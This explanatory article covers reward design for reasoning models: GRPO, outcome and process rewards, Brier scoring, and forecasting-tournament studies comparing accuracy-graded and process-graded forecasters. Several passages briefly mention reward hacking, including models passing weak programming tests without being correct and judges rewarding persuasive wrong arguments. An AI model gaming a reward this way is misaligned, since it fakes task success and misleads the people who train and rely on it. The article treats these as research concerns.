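# Judged usefulness and scored accuracy as rewards for model reasoning

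## Two ways to reward reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working a trace, and it can run to thousands of words, including false starts and corrections. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely.

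The reward can come from a program or a judge. A program can reward scored accuracy by comparing the model's answer with the known solution or, for a forecast, with what later happened. A judge, who may be a person or another model, can read the response and rate how sound the reasoning is (judged quality) or how much it helped (judged usefulness). The program can reward bad reasoning that reaches a right answer, and the judge can be persuaded by an argument for a wrong one.

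### How a reward changes a model

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used training method (the "policy" is the model being trained). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it again to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

Take one mathematics problem with a known answer. The model answers it several times, and because it picks its words partly at random, the responses differ. (For DeepSeek-R1 the number was 16 per question.) A grader gives each response a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then works out how far each response stands above or below the rest of its group:

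$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses, and $A_i$ is the "advantage" of response $i$. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. An exercise in *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

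The division matters more when successes are rare. If one response in sixteen is right, its advantage is about 3.9, while each of the fifteen wrong ones gets about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces the one correct response. If all sixteen are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, as *RePO* (2025) points out.

GRPO compares responses within a group because questions differ in difficulty. As Bista notes, a reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard theorem and poor on easy arithmetic, so GRPO measures each reward against the group average. An older method, PPO, measures rewards against the predictions of a second network, usually of comparable size, and GRPO avoids the computation needed to train it. GRPO also limits how much its objective can gain from changing a response's probability in a single update, and it subtracts a penalty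 when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

This arithmetic is the same wherever the rewards come from. A zero produces the same update whether it means that the answer was wrong or that a reader found the explanation unhelpful.

### What the grader looks at and how the grader decides

Discussions of reward often conflate which part of the response the grader evaluates with what the grader bases the verdict on.

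An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the steps of the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* tests GRPO with both. In the outcome version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, so a step that contributed nothing receives as much credit as the step that solved the problem, as *FIPO* (2026) observes. In the process version, a separate model scores each step, the algorithm rescales those scores across the group of responses to the same question, and a token's advantage is the sum of the rescaled scores from its own step onward. A bad step therefore lowers the credit for itself and the steps before it, but not for later steps.

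The verdict can come from a check against the truth or from a judge's opinion. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a program tests whether the response is correct and returns a fixed reward if it is, and zero otherwise. The program replaces a reward model, which is trained to predict a judge's preferences. Human and machine judges often use a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the response.

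In practice the two matters tend to come in fixed pairs. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as reliable (given a trustworthy checker) but sparse, and process rewards as denser but usually the product of learned models, which can be biased and which a model in training can learn to exploit. That's a fair description of common practice. But it makes it easy to think that grading an answer means checking it and that grading reasoning means having an opinion about it, and neither has to be so. All four combinations exist:

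| | Check against the truth | Judge's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | Answer key | Preference vote between two answers |
| **Reasoning** | Proof checker | Usefulness rating of a rationale |

DeepSeek-R1's training includes an example of each entry in the top row. For mathematics, the model had to give its final answer in a set format, such as in a box, so that a program could compare it with the key. For programming problems, the program ran the model's code against test cases. General requests have no key, so DeepSeek had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of responses. It ran each comparison four times with the order shuffled, then trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 such pairs. The helpfulness reward depended on judgment, but it covered only the summary that the user sees, not the reasoning trace.

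A proof checker, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by the rules of logic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both among the sources of verifiable reward. Proofs are a special case because the reasoning is itself the requested answer. A program can partially check an ordinary trace by recomputing the intermediate arithmetic, an option that *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) mentions, or by extracting individual claims and comparing each with known facts, as in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026).

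An example of the last combination would be a forecasting site where people attach a written rationale to each forecast and other users rate how helpful the rationale was. Those ratings are not checked against any fact about the world. They also don't quite measure soundness, because a reader may value a poor argument for one link in it, or get nothing from an excellent argument they already knew.

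*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that a model can find outputs that pass a check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak test cases in programming. DeepSeek still preferred checks for reasoning tasks over learned reward models, whether those graded answers or steps. It declined to use the reward models because it considered them prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

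### Scoring a probability

An answer key works when an answer is simply right or wrong. A forecast is usually a probability, and if someone gives rain a 75% chance and it rains, "right" is not quite the word. The usual solution is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

$$(p - x)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 75% forecast costs $(0.75 - 1)^2 = 0.0625$ if it rains and 0.5625 if it stays dry. A forecast of 50% costs 0.25 either way. Lower is better, and the scale runs from 0 to 1.

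The original Brier score uses a second scale, which runs from 0 to 2. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) added up the squared differences for every possible outcome. A 75% forecast of rain is also a 25% forecast of no rain, so when it rains the score is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. For yes-or-no questions, the original score is always double the score that counts only one outcome, so 0.20 on the original scale equals 0.10 on the other. Both versions remain in use.

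Forecasting contests have used the Brier score for years. It was the official metric of a US intelligence tournament with more than 200 questions, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). Good Judgment Open also uses it, while Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

Squaring the error avoids a serious flaw in simpler rules, which reward exaggeration. In *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of course notes, Zhang and Ding consider a rule that awards a forecast of $p$ with $p$ points if the event happens and $1 - p$ if it does not. Someone who believes that snow has a 60% chance can expect 0.52 points for forecasting 60% and 0.60 points for forecasting 100%. Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that penalizing the absolute difference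 between forecast and outcome has the same defect, since for any belief other than 50%, the best forecast under that rule is 0 or 1.

With the Brier score the incentive disappears. Suppose the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$. With probability $q$ the event happens and costs $(1-p)^2$; with probability $1-q$ it does not, and costs $p^2$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

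The term $q(1-q)$ comes from the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on $p$. The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so stating $q$ is the only best policy. In the snow example, the average penalty is 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.40 for claiming certainty. Forecasters don't know the true probability, but the same algebra holds if $q$ is the probability they believe, so they minimize the penalty they expect by reporting it. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theory.

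But an honest forecaster can still score poorly. Brier gives an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which gave higher chances to some occasions than to others, scored 0.19. Reasoning can improve the score by helping a forecaster tell wet days from dry ones, which moves the forecaster's beliefs nearer to 0 or 1, where $q(1-q)$ is small.

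Flipping the score's sign turns it into a reward. This reward can also fix a weakness of ordinary answer keys, which reward a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model state its confidence along with its answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on the confidence. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states its confidence honestly, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real confidence in it.

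That reward needs both parts. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier one at the same weight, the model could again do better by being deliberately wrong. A surely wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn about −0.19 on average.

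### Sound reasoning and right answers

Reasoning can be sound or unsound, and it can lead to a right or wrong answer. The table shows what happens in each of the four cases when the reward depends only on the answer and when it comes from a judge who reads the reasoning.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Answer check: rewards, correctly. Judge: normally rewards, correctly. | Answer check: withholds reward, although the reasoning was good. Judge: can reward the reasoning. |
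| **Unsound reasoning** | Answer check: rewards by mistake. Judge: rewards by mistake if the flaw goes unnoticed. | Answer check: withholds reward, correctly. Judge: rewards by mistake if the argument persuades. |

A flawed-but-correct solution is a trace that reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning. An old schoolroom example is simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The method is invalid, because crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. If the outcome reward only checks the final answer against a key, the 16/64 solution earns full reward, and GRPO then makes every step of it more likely, including the crossing-out. A judge who knows fractions would reject the solution, and so would a check on the individual steps.

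How often sound reasoning ends in a wrong answer depends heavily on the subject. It should rarely happen in mathematics, because valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion, and the exceptions are mostly errors in the answer key or answers that the program misreads. It happens often in forecasting. When someone forecasts 80% for excellent reasons, the event still fails to happen one time in five, and the forecaster then gets a Brier score of 0.64, where lower is better. Someone who said 5% on a whim would score close to zero on the same question. A single outcome is a noisy sign of how good a forecast was, so the better forecaster gets a better Brier score only on average over many questions.

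The judge's characteristic mistake is to reward unsound reasoning for a wrong answer, because a judge responds to how convincing an argument is, and wrong answers can come with convincing arguments. The answer check doesn't make this mistake as long as the key is correct. A judge who could verify every step wouldn't make it either. A proof checker comes close to doing that, but only for arguments that someone can write in a formal language. The reasons for expecting one candidate to win an election don't take that form. For election forecasts, a developer can wait for the result, ask a judge about the reasoning, or do both.

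## Forecasters graded on their explanations or on their accuracy

Psychologists tried both kinds of reward on people before developers tried them on reasoning models. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 people through ten months of a forecasting tournament. They graded some on accuracy, some on their reasoning, and some on an equal mix of the two. The people graded on accuracy made better forecasts than those graded on reasoning, but the latter wrote rationales that changed more readers' minds.

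Psychologists call it outcome accountability when people must answer for their results, and process accountability when they must answer for how they worked. "Process" is broader here than in "process reward" because it can include how much research someone did as well as the steps of an argument.

### The laboratory case for grading the process

Most earlier experiments favored process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews studies that compared people who expected to explain their methods with people who expected to be judged on their results. Those who expected to explain their methods were less inclined to keep putting money into something that was failing. Their probability estimates were better calibrated, meaning closer to how often things happened, and they searched the available information more thoroughly.

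Psychologists had two main explanations. The first was that people judged on results feel exposed, because results depend partly on luck, and the pressure makes their thinking rigid. People judged on their method are safe as long as they can defend it. The second was that asking people about their method directs their attention to it, while demanding accuracy doesn't show them how to achieve it. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared that demand to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

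But the laboratory comparisons had problems. As Patil and colleagues point out, participants in the process groups usually didn't know which methods their evaluators approved of, so they had to prepare for any objection, which encourages careful, even-handed thinking. Employees who know the approved methods can just follow them, even the bad ones. Many experimenters also promised the process groups an interview about their thinking but offered the outcome groups only a bonus, so the process groups may have done better partly because they felt more respected.

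The advantage of process accountability also depended on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability helped when the effects of the cues added up, but not when the effect of one cue depended on another. The researchers' explanation is that having to justify a judgment improves the analysis of cues one by one, which works only in the additive case, but doesn't improve judgment by resemblance to remembered examples.

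Some of the evidence has since weakened. Sluga's later doctoral thesis, *Hour of Judgment*, found almost no independent replications in this literature and one failed attempt to repeat the sunk-cost result. His own experiments favored outcome accountability more than the earlier work did.

Chang and colleagues had three reasons to doubt that the laboratory results would apply to forecasting. Most of the experiments used tasks that involved little luck, so a good method fairly reliably produced a good result. Nearly all lasted a single session, so participants had no time to learn from their mistakes. And the experimenters already knew the right answers and could specify the best way to reach them, which is impossible when forecasting next year's elections or wars.

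The choice also mattered to the US intelligence agencies, which faced angry demands for accountability after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers list the eight official standards for analysts' work as of 2007, only one of which concerned accuracy. They argue that people can game either system. Analysts graded on process can focus on looking rigorous to their superiors, and analysts graded on outcomes can seek out easy questions or get their errors reclassified as "almost right". Since nobody knew which problem was worse, they called for experiments. Both later co-wrote the tournament study with three colleagues.

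### One tournament, three ways of grading

The experiment ran from August 2014 to June 2015, in the fourth season of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Participants gave probabilities on 137 questions, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015 and whether an EU country would have a confirmed case of Ebola before June. They could attach a rationale to each forecast and revise it until the question closed. They were unusually educated (58% had postgraduate training), and 39% had played the season before. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams of roughly 13.

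Everyone in the three conditions first took the same 90-minute online course. Its guidelines go by the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The first word covers reasoning about probability:

- **C**omparison classes: start from how often similar events have happened.
- **H**unt for information.
- **A**djust forecasts as news arrives and time passes.
- **M**odels: look for mathematical and statistical ones.
- **P**ost-mortems: go back over past successes and mistakes.
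- **S**elect the questions on which effort is likely to pay off.

The second word, KNOW, covers politics. Its guidelines are to **K**now the power players and what constrains them, learn the **N**orms and protocols of institutions, consider **O**ther perspectives such as popular movements, and remember **W**ildcards, events nobody can foresee. The researchers urged people to judge for themselves which guidelines suited each question.

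The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three groups. They told the outcome group that only accuracy counted, and gave its members a Brier score and a ranking each time one of their questions resolved, about three times a month. They told the process group that only the quality of their explanations counted, and that bad luck on a question could not hurt their score. This group received a process score once a month. The hybrid group received both scores, weighted equally.

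The process group still learned how each question turned out, so they could estimate their own accuracy and choose to care about it. This limits the analogy with training a model. In GRPO the update depends only on the reward, so a model graded purely on its reasoning would get no separate signal about its accuracy.

### Inside the process score

The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it was based on forecasters' recorded behavior rather than anyone's opinion. The researchers chose four behaviors that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three seasons: how often forecasters revised each forecast, how many links they included in each rationale, how many news stories they opened on the platform, and how many rationales they nominated as especially useful. For people in teams, they added measures such as how many upvotes a forecaster gave to teammates' comments. They weighted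 the behaviors equally and scaled the result so that the lowest scorer got 0 points and the highest got 50. Forecasters knew the general method but not which behaviors counted, so this half was hard to inflate on purpose.

This half of the score measures activity rather than scored accuracy or judged quality. A program could compute it without using the text of the rationale or the outcome of the question.

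The other 50 points came from readers. *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, published with the paper, gives an example from a question about whether anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over part of Syria before March 2015. One forecaster said 15%, explaining that the plan would need hundreds of US aircraft, would cost about $1 billion a month and had no UN mandate. A second forecaster read this, rated it 4 out of 5 ("very useful") and lowered her own forecast from 30% to 15%. No announcement came, so her revision cut her penalty from 0.18 to 0.045 on the 0-to-2 Brier scale used throughout this experiment.

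The readers were trained forecasters from another part of the tournament who were not competing with the writers. They did not see the writer's name, condition or probability. They gave each rationale a single 1-to-5 rating for both how much it helped with their own estimate and how insightfully it applied the training, so the rating mixed judged usefulness with judged quality. Readers gave 105,216 ratings of 9,812 rationales, an average of nearly eleven per rationale, and the researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters.

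The usefulness ratings were new that season, and the researchers wanted to check them before sharing them. So for the first three months participants saw examples of good rationales, and they received their own scores only afterwards. The supplement's sample letter to the process group opens by saying that the recipient will be judged on accuracy, but then describes only process measures. This is probably a mistake in the template, but if the letter was sent in that form, it would have made the conditions less distinct.

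Forecasters graded on their rationales received higher ratings for them, by an average of 0.17 points in the process group and 0.14 in the hybrid group, compared with the outcome group. Most of this came from length. The process and hybrid groups wrote longer rationales and reported using more of the training concepts, and after adjusting for both, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The extra length isn't necessarily padding, since a longer rationale can hold more evidence. Forecasters with better (lower) Brier scores also tended to get higher usefulness ratings. The correlation across forecasters was −0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation.

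### Who forecast better

For the main comparison, Chang and colleagues averaged all the forecasts in each condition for every day a question was open, then scored each average as if it came from one forecaster.

| Graded on | Group Brier score (0 to 2, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Half outcome, half process | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

For comparison, a forecaster who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The outcome group scored about the same as a forecaster who always puts 63% on the answer that turns out to be right, and the process group scored about the same as one who always puts 59% on it. The gap between the two groups is 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions but very unlikely to be due to chance. The process group also did significantly worse than the hybrid group, by 0.15 standard deviations.

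The difference between individuals was smaller. Members of the process group had Brier scores about 0.018 worse than members of the outcome group. The baseline, for people who worked alone and were graded on outcomes, was about 0.37. The difference is barely statistically significant, and it disappears when the researchers measure error by absolute distance instead of the Brier score. They found no significant difference between individuals in the hybrid and outcome groups.

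Why would the crowds differ more than their members? One possibility comes from the arithmetic of averaging. For any set of forecasts $p_i$ with average $\bar{p}$, and an outcome $x$ of 1 or 0,

$$(\bar{p} - x)^2 = \text{mean}\left[(p_i - x)^2\right] - \text{var}(p_i)$$

so a crowd's penalty is its members' average penalty minus the spread of their forecasts. A crowd whose members think alike gains less from averaging. If grading on process pushed people toward similar methods and similar forecasts, the process crowd would fall further behind than its members did. But the study does not report the spread, and its two analyses weight people and days differently, so this is a guess.

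The researchers predicted that process accountability would work better at first, because guidelines protect newcomers from common errors, and that outcome accountability would work better later, as people discovered what worked. The process group had no early advantage in Brier scores. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, and the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. For the crowds, the gap between the groups grew only slightly over the season.

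The gap between the crowds widened more clearly over the life of each question. In the statistical model, the process crowd was 0.021 behind on the day an early-season question opened and 0.063 behind on the day it closed. Both crowds improved as news came in, but the outcome crowd improved more. This is a little surprising, because the process score rewarded frequent revisions. Forecasters may not have known that, since the researchers kept the exact behaviors being scored secret.

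Chang and colleagues also report the crowds' results by absolute distance, and on that measure the outcome group's lead grew much more over the season. Those figures deserve less weight because absolute distance favors exaggerated forecasts. The outcome group could have improved its score partly by moving its probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

The researchers argue that the outcome group did better because people graded on results can try a method and drop it if it fails, while people graded on process feel tied to the approved methods. Forecasters ticked boxes to report which of the ten CHAMPS KNOW concepts they had used, averaging 1.6 per rationale. Those who reported using more were more accurate, and the link was about equally strong in all three conditions. This suggests that the process group wasn't ticking boxes just to look good, which should have weakened the link in that group. Yet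 the process group still forecast less accurately than outcome-graded people who reported using the same number of concepts.

Box-ticking doesn't seem to explain the result, but the researchers didn't test their own explanation either, because they did not measure how much anyone experimented. Other differences between the conditions could have produced the same result. The outcome group got its scores sooner and more often, and was scored on the same measure the researchers later used to compare the groups. Process-graded forecasters may also have spent time on writing that others spent on forecasting.

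### What the rationales did for readers

When readers saw a rationale from the process group, it led them to revise their forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. Both differences from the outcome group were significant.

Across all conditions, 85% of these revisions made the reader's forecast more accurate, and the average gain per revision did not differ significantly between conditions. At that 85% rate, 1,000 views of process-group rationales would produce about 90 improved forecasts, and 1,000 views of outcome-group rationales about 70. Readers as a whole benefited more from the process group's rationales because they revised their forecasts more often after reading them.

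This is some evidence against the worry that rewarding people for reasoning that raters judge to be good leads to persuasive errors. If the process score had taught people to argue convincingly for wrong forecasts, their readers should have gained less from each revision, but no such loss showed up. The test was mild, though. The raters had taken the same course as the writers, which may have made them harder to fool than ordinary readers, and only half of the process score depended on their judgment.

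The 85% figure is also less impressive than it seems. Forecasts tend to improve as a question's closing date approaches, so some of these revisions would have helped even if the reader had seen no rationale. The researchers had no comparison group of readers who saw no rationales, and they relied on readers to report which rationale had prompted a revision. The next section discusses whether the rationales that readers rate most highly are the ones that help them most.

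Members of the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group, and their rationales were nearly as persuasive as the process group's. This result was not guaranteed, since earlier research on teams had found that people given two competing goals may pursue one and neglect the other. The researchers tested only equal weights, so the experiment doesn't show what a different balance would do. Developers have tried similar mixtures as rewards for models.

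### How far to trust the comparison

Random assignment makes the comparison of the three conditions a fairly trustworthy test of these particular scoring systems. One small weakness is that a larger share of people stayed in the outcome condition than in the process condition (86% versus 78% among those working alone, and 85% versus 81% in teams). Nobody knows whether the people who left were better or worse forecasters than those who stayed.

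A fourth group, with no accountability at all, scored 0.411, far worse than the others. Chang and colleagues compared this with a separate outcome-graded group that scored 0.282, and concluded that outcome accountability was about twice as effective as process accountability. That conclusion is weakly supported, because the no-accountability forecasters used a separate platform, joined through press coverage, met fewer entry requirements, and received neither training nor feedback. The paper also describes their assignment inconsistently, as random on the separate platform in the methods section, but as non-random, with poorly matched groups, in the results section. The missing training may not matter much, because untrained outcome-graded forecasters scored 0.269, slightly better than the 0.277 of trained ones. The other differences could still explain much of the gap.

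The larger difficulty is that no group was rewarded for judged usefulness alone. Half of the process score counted behaviors, and the other half mixed usefulness with skill in applying the training. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of trying to help readers from the effect of trying to look diligent. A group graded only on usefulness might have forecast better or worse than the process group.

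The researchers also acknowledge that they had only one chance to design each condition. A defender of process accountability could argue that the guidelines were vague or mistaken or that feedback came too slowly, while a critic of the outcome condition could argue that it won because its score was simpler and arrived faster.

Chang and colleagues respond to the criticism that their guidelines were weak. They concede that they can never be certain a better set didn't exist. But they had spent three years testing theirs, and in earlier experiments people who took the training forecast more accurately than people who didn't. The behaviors included in the score had also predicted accuracy in the past. They add that few organizations test their own guidelines nearly as carefully.

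This is a good answer to the claim that the guidelines were arbitrary, but it has two gaps. First, the course did not detectably change the accuracy of the outcome-graded crowd this season, so the guidelines may have helped less than before. Second, showing that guidelines help the people who learn them doesn't show that grading people on following them helps. The outcome group had the same guidelines and was free to ignore them.

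The setting favored learning from results because more than 130 questions resolved clearly over ten months. Chang and colleagues think their findings apply best to tasks with moderate unavoidable uncertainty. They expect process accountability to work better where people need to coordinate, or where following standard practice leads more reliably to a good result.

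## Whether explanations that readers find useful make forecasts better

In the tournament, readers changed their forecasts more often after reading rationales from people graded on process. That result compares groups of writers, but anyone using readers' ratings as a reward also needs to know whether the individual rationales that readers rate higher help them more. Researchers later examined this using the tournament's texts. They found that highly rated rationales changed more minds. They also found, with less certainty, that these changes were no more likely to be improvements.

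### Why anyone would reward an explanation

In *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (2024), a founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch argues that the reasons behind a forecast are often worth more than the probability. Tournaments rank people on accuracy over many questions, so even the best forecasters have little time to study any one question or write down what they know. The author asks whether readers would rather have decent forecasts on more than 700 questions about AI safety, or well-researched facts, reasons and models for a few of them. A campaign manager deciding where to advertise next needs a model of how voters behave, which the candidate's odds of winning don't provide.

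One commenter on the essay pointed out that rationales take effort to produce and that numbers can be useful without them. People rely on weather forecasts without following the meteorology, because the forecasts have a track record. A large shift in a crowd's forecast is informative even if nobody explains it, and a gap between two people's numbers shows where it would be worth discussing their reasons. The author accepted the point about shifts but doubted that the other uses matter much. The same commenter suspected that people often ask for reasons because they distrust the numbers, in which case explanations written by an AI might not reassure them. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, thought the essay was really asking for in-depth research.

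A FutureSearch employee added that reasons help when combining forecasts. If two advisers both say 70%, nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether they relied on the same report or found separate evidence. If they relied on the same report, the combined estimate should stay near 70%. If they each started from even odds and found separate evidence, each has evidence worth odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying these odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84%.

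Another commenter proposed replacing the upvote with a button marked "update your forecast". Writers would earn prestige for changing readers' minds, and more prestige if the changes improved the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already turned a similar idea into a formula. They wanted teams of forecasters to compete at improving each other's forecasts, and they proposed scoring a rationale by how much its readers' Brier scores improve:

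$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[(p_n - y_n)^2 - (p_n + \Delta_n - y_n)^2\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of readings, $p_n$ is a reader's forecast beforehand, $\Delta_n$ is the change after reading, and $y_n$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A rationale that moves people the wrong way gets a negative score. Readers who don't change their forecast contribute zero, so the formula splits into two factors:

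$$\text{help per reading} = \text{chance of an update} \times \text{average gain per update}$$

The reader who lowered her forecast of a Syrian no-fly zone from 30% to 15% improved her score by 0.0675 on the 0-to-1 scale. If nine other people read the same rationale and did not change their forecasts, it improved scores by an average of just under 0.007 per reading.

Karger and colleagues wanted to reward helpfulness rather than persuasiveness because they thought a team might win an argument and leave its opponents less accurate. However, their formula gives every rationale a score of zero, however good it is, when no reader updates. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament that gave specialists and generalists incentives to share their best arguments about threats to humanity. After four months of discussion, neither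 side had materially changed the other's views.

### Ratings, updates and improvements

Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, measured both factors and compared them with readers' ratings. From the rationales that the tournament's readers had rated, they kept the 8,498 with at least ten words and three ratings. They gave each of these comments up to three scores:

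- **Rating:** how useful readers found it, on a five-point scale.
- **Influence:** how often readers updated their forecasts after reading it.
- **Benefit:** whether those updates made the forecasts more accurate. Only 4,317 comments had prompted an update and so received this score.

The correlation between rating and influence was .45, so readers tended to act on the comments they rated highly. The correlation between rating and benefit was .01, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between influence and benefit was .06, which is statistically significant but accounts for less than half a percent of the variation.

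The researchers also tried to predict each score from the comment's text. One prediction used only length (the square root of the word count), and the other used content, including phrases, parts of speech and the kinds of things the nouns referred to. The table shows how well each prediction correlated with the real scores of comments held back for testing.

| Predicted from | Rating | Influence | Benefit |
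|---|---|---|---|
| Length | .59 | .24 | .02 |
| Content | .76 | .37 | .21 |

A comment's length alone predicted well how useful readers would say it was, but it was a poor predictor of whether the comment would help them. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that what people believe is useful is not always useful.

### What a correlation of .01 can show

A typical benefit score depends on only one or two people, because a rationale in this system had about eleven readers on average and roughly one reading in ten led to an update. The researchers recorded only whether accuracy rose or fell, because the size of a change also depended on things like the reader's skill and the time left until the question closed.

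A yes-or-no result from a single update is mostly luck, and luck pulls correlations towards zero. Suppose that half of all comments improve 90% of the forecasts they change, and the other half improve 80%. (The average is then 85%, the figure that Chang and colleagues reported.) Imagine a perfect rater who always knows which half a comment belongs to. If each comment has a single update, the correlation between this rater's verdicts and the measured benefit is only

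$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}} \approx 0.14$$

The numerator is the standard deviation of the comments' true success rates, and the denominator is the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no result. With four updates per comment instead of one, the perfect rater's correlation rises to about .27.

With 4,317 comments, the margin of error on a correlation of .01 is about .03 either way, so the data allow a value as high as .04. Under the made-up success rates above, a value of .04 would mean that ratings had a true correlation of almost .3 with success rates, which is a respectable degree of skill. If comments differ more than this in how often they help, luck obscures less of the raters' skill, and the near-zero result is stronger evidence against them. The study can't determine whether comments differ that much.

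The content model did better partly because its test was easier. Schwartz and colleagues trained it to predict benefit, then tested it on 500 comments that had more than three updates each and therefore less noisy scores. Its correlation of .21 is good evidence that some comments helped more reliably than others and that the text contained signs of this. It is weaker evidence that readers missed those signs, because the researchers don't report how ratings correlated with benefit among the same 500 comments.

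Even if the true correlation between a comment's rating and its benefit per update is zero, highly rated comments can still improve forecasts more in total. Suppose a highly rated comment changes the forecasts of 12 readers in 100, a poorly rated one changes 6, and each change improves the Brier score by 0.03 on average. The total improvement is 0.36 for the first comment and 0.18 for the second, because the first prompts twice as many updates of the same average quality. The process-graded rationales in the tournament helped readers in the same way.

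This depends on updates improving forecasts on average, as they did among these trained forecasters. If the average update made forecasts worse, the highest-rated comments would do the most damage. A model trained on ratings would get better at changing minds, but these correlations are no evidence that it would learn to change them in the right direction.

After adjusting for length, Schwartz and colleagues found that comments referring to news and articles tended to get high ratings and prompt updates, but did not tend to make readers' forecasts more accurate. Comments that mentioned dates tended to prompt updates that did not help. The comments that did help had more adverbs, more negative words such as "no" and "unlikely", and more conjunctions such as "though" and "whereas". The researchers see the conjunctions as a sign of flexible thinking, because they connect two ideas in one sentence.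 The result for negative words may simply reflect how the questions resolved. If most of the events never happened, a comment that pushed readers towards "no" would usually have helped them, even if its reasoning was poor.

### Sixty signs of good and bad reasoning

Another approach is to test whether the text of a rationale predicts its writer's accuracy. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues looked for two habits. The first was using comparison classes, the C in CHAMPS KNOW. Asked whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range that summer, one forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another used a comparison class, noting that the last known launch of that kind had been two years earlier. The second habit was dialectical complexity, or weighing opposing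 considerations ("however") instead of listing reasons on one side ("moreover").

Both habits correlated with accuracy. Among 485 paid forecasters in a 2019 tournament, the correlations were .18 for comparison classes and .20 for dialectical complexity, compared with .12 for word count. In the older tournament that included the accountability experiment, they were .32 and .28. Forecasters' own reports of using comparison classes were less closely related to accuracy than what they wrote. Ticking a box to report using them had a correlation of .15 with accuracy, compared with .33 when a program looked for comparison classes in the text.

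Language models have since made it practical to look for many more habits. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) listed sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers. These include statistical reasoning from past data, reliance on gut feeling, extreme confidence, and reducing a complex situation to a simple story. OpenAI's GPT-4o read 55,463 rationales from the older tournament and scored each pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The researchers then combined the scores into a single number, choosing weights to predict accuracy and testing them on rationales not used to choose them.

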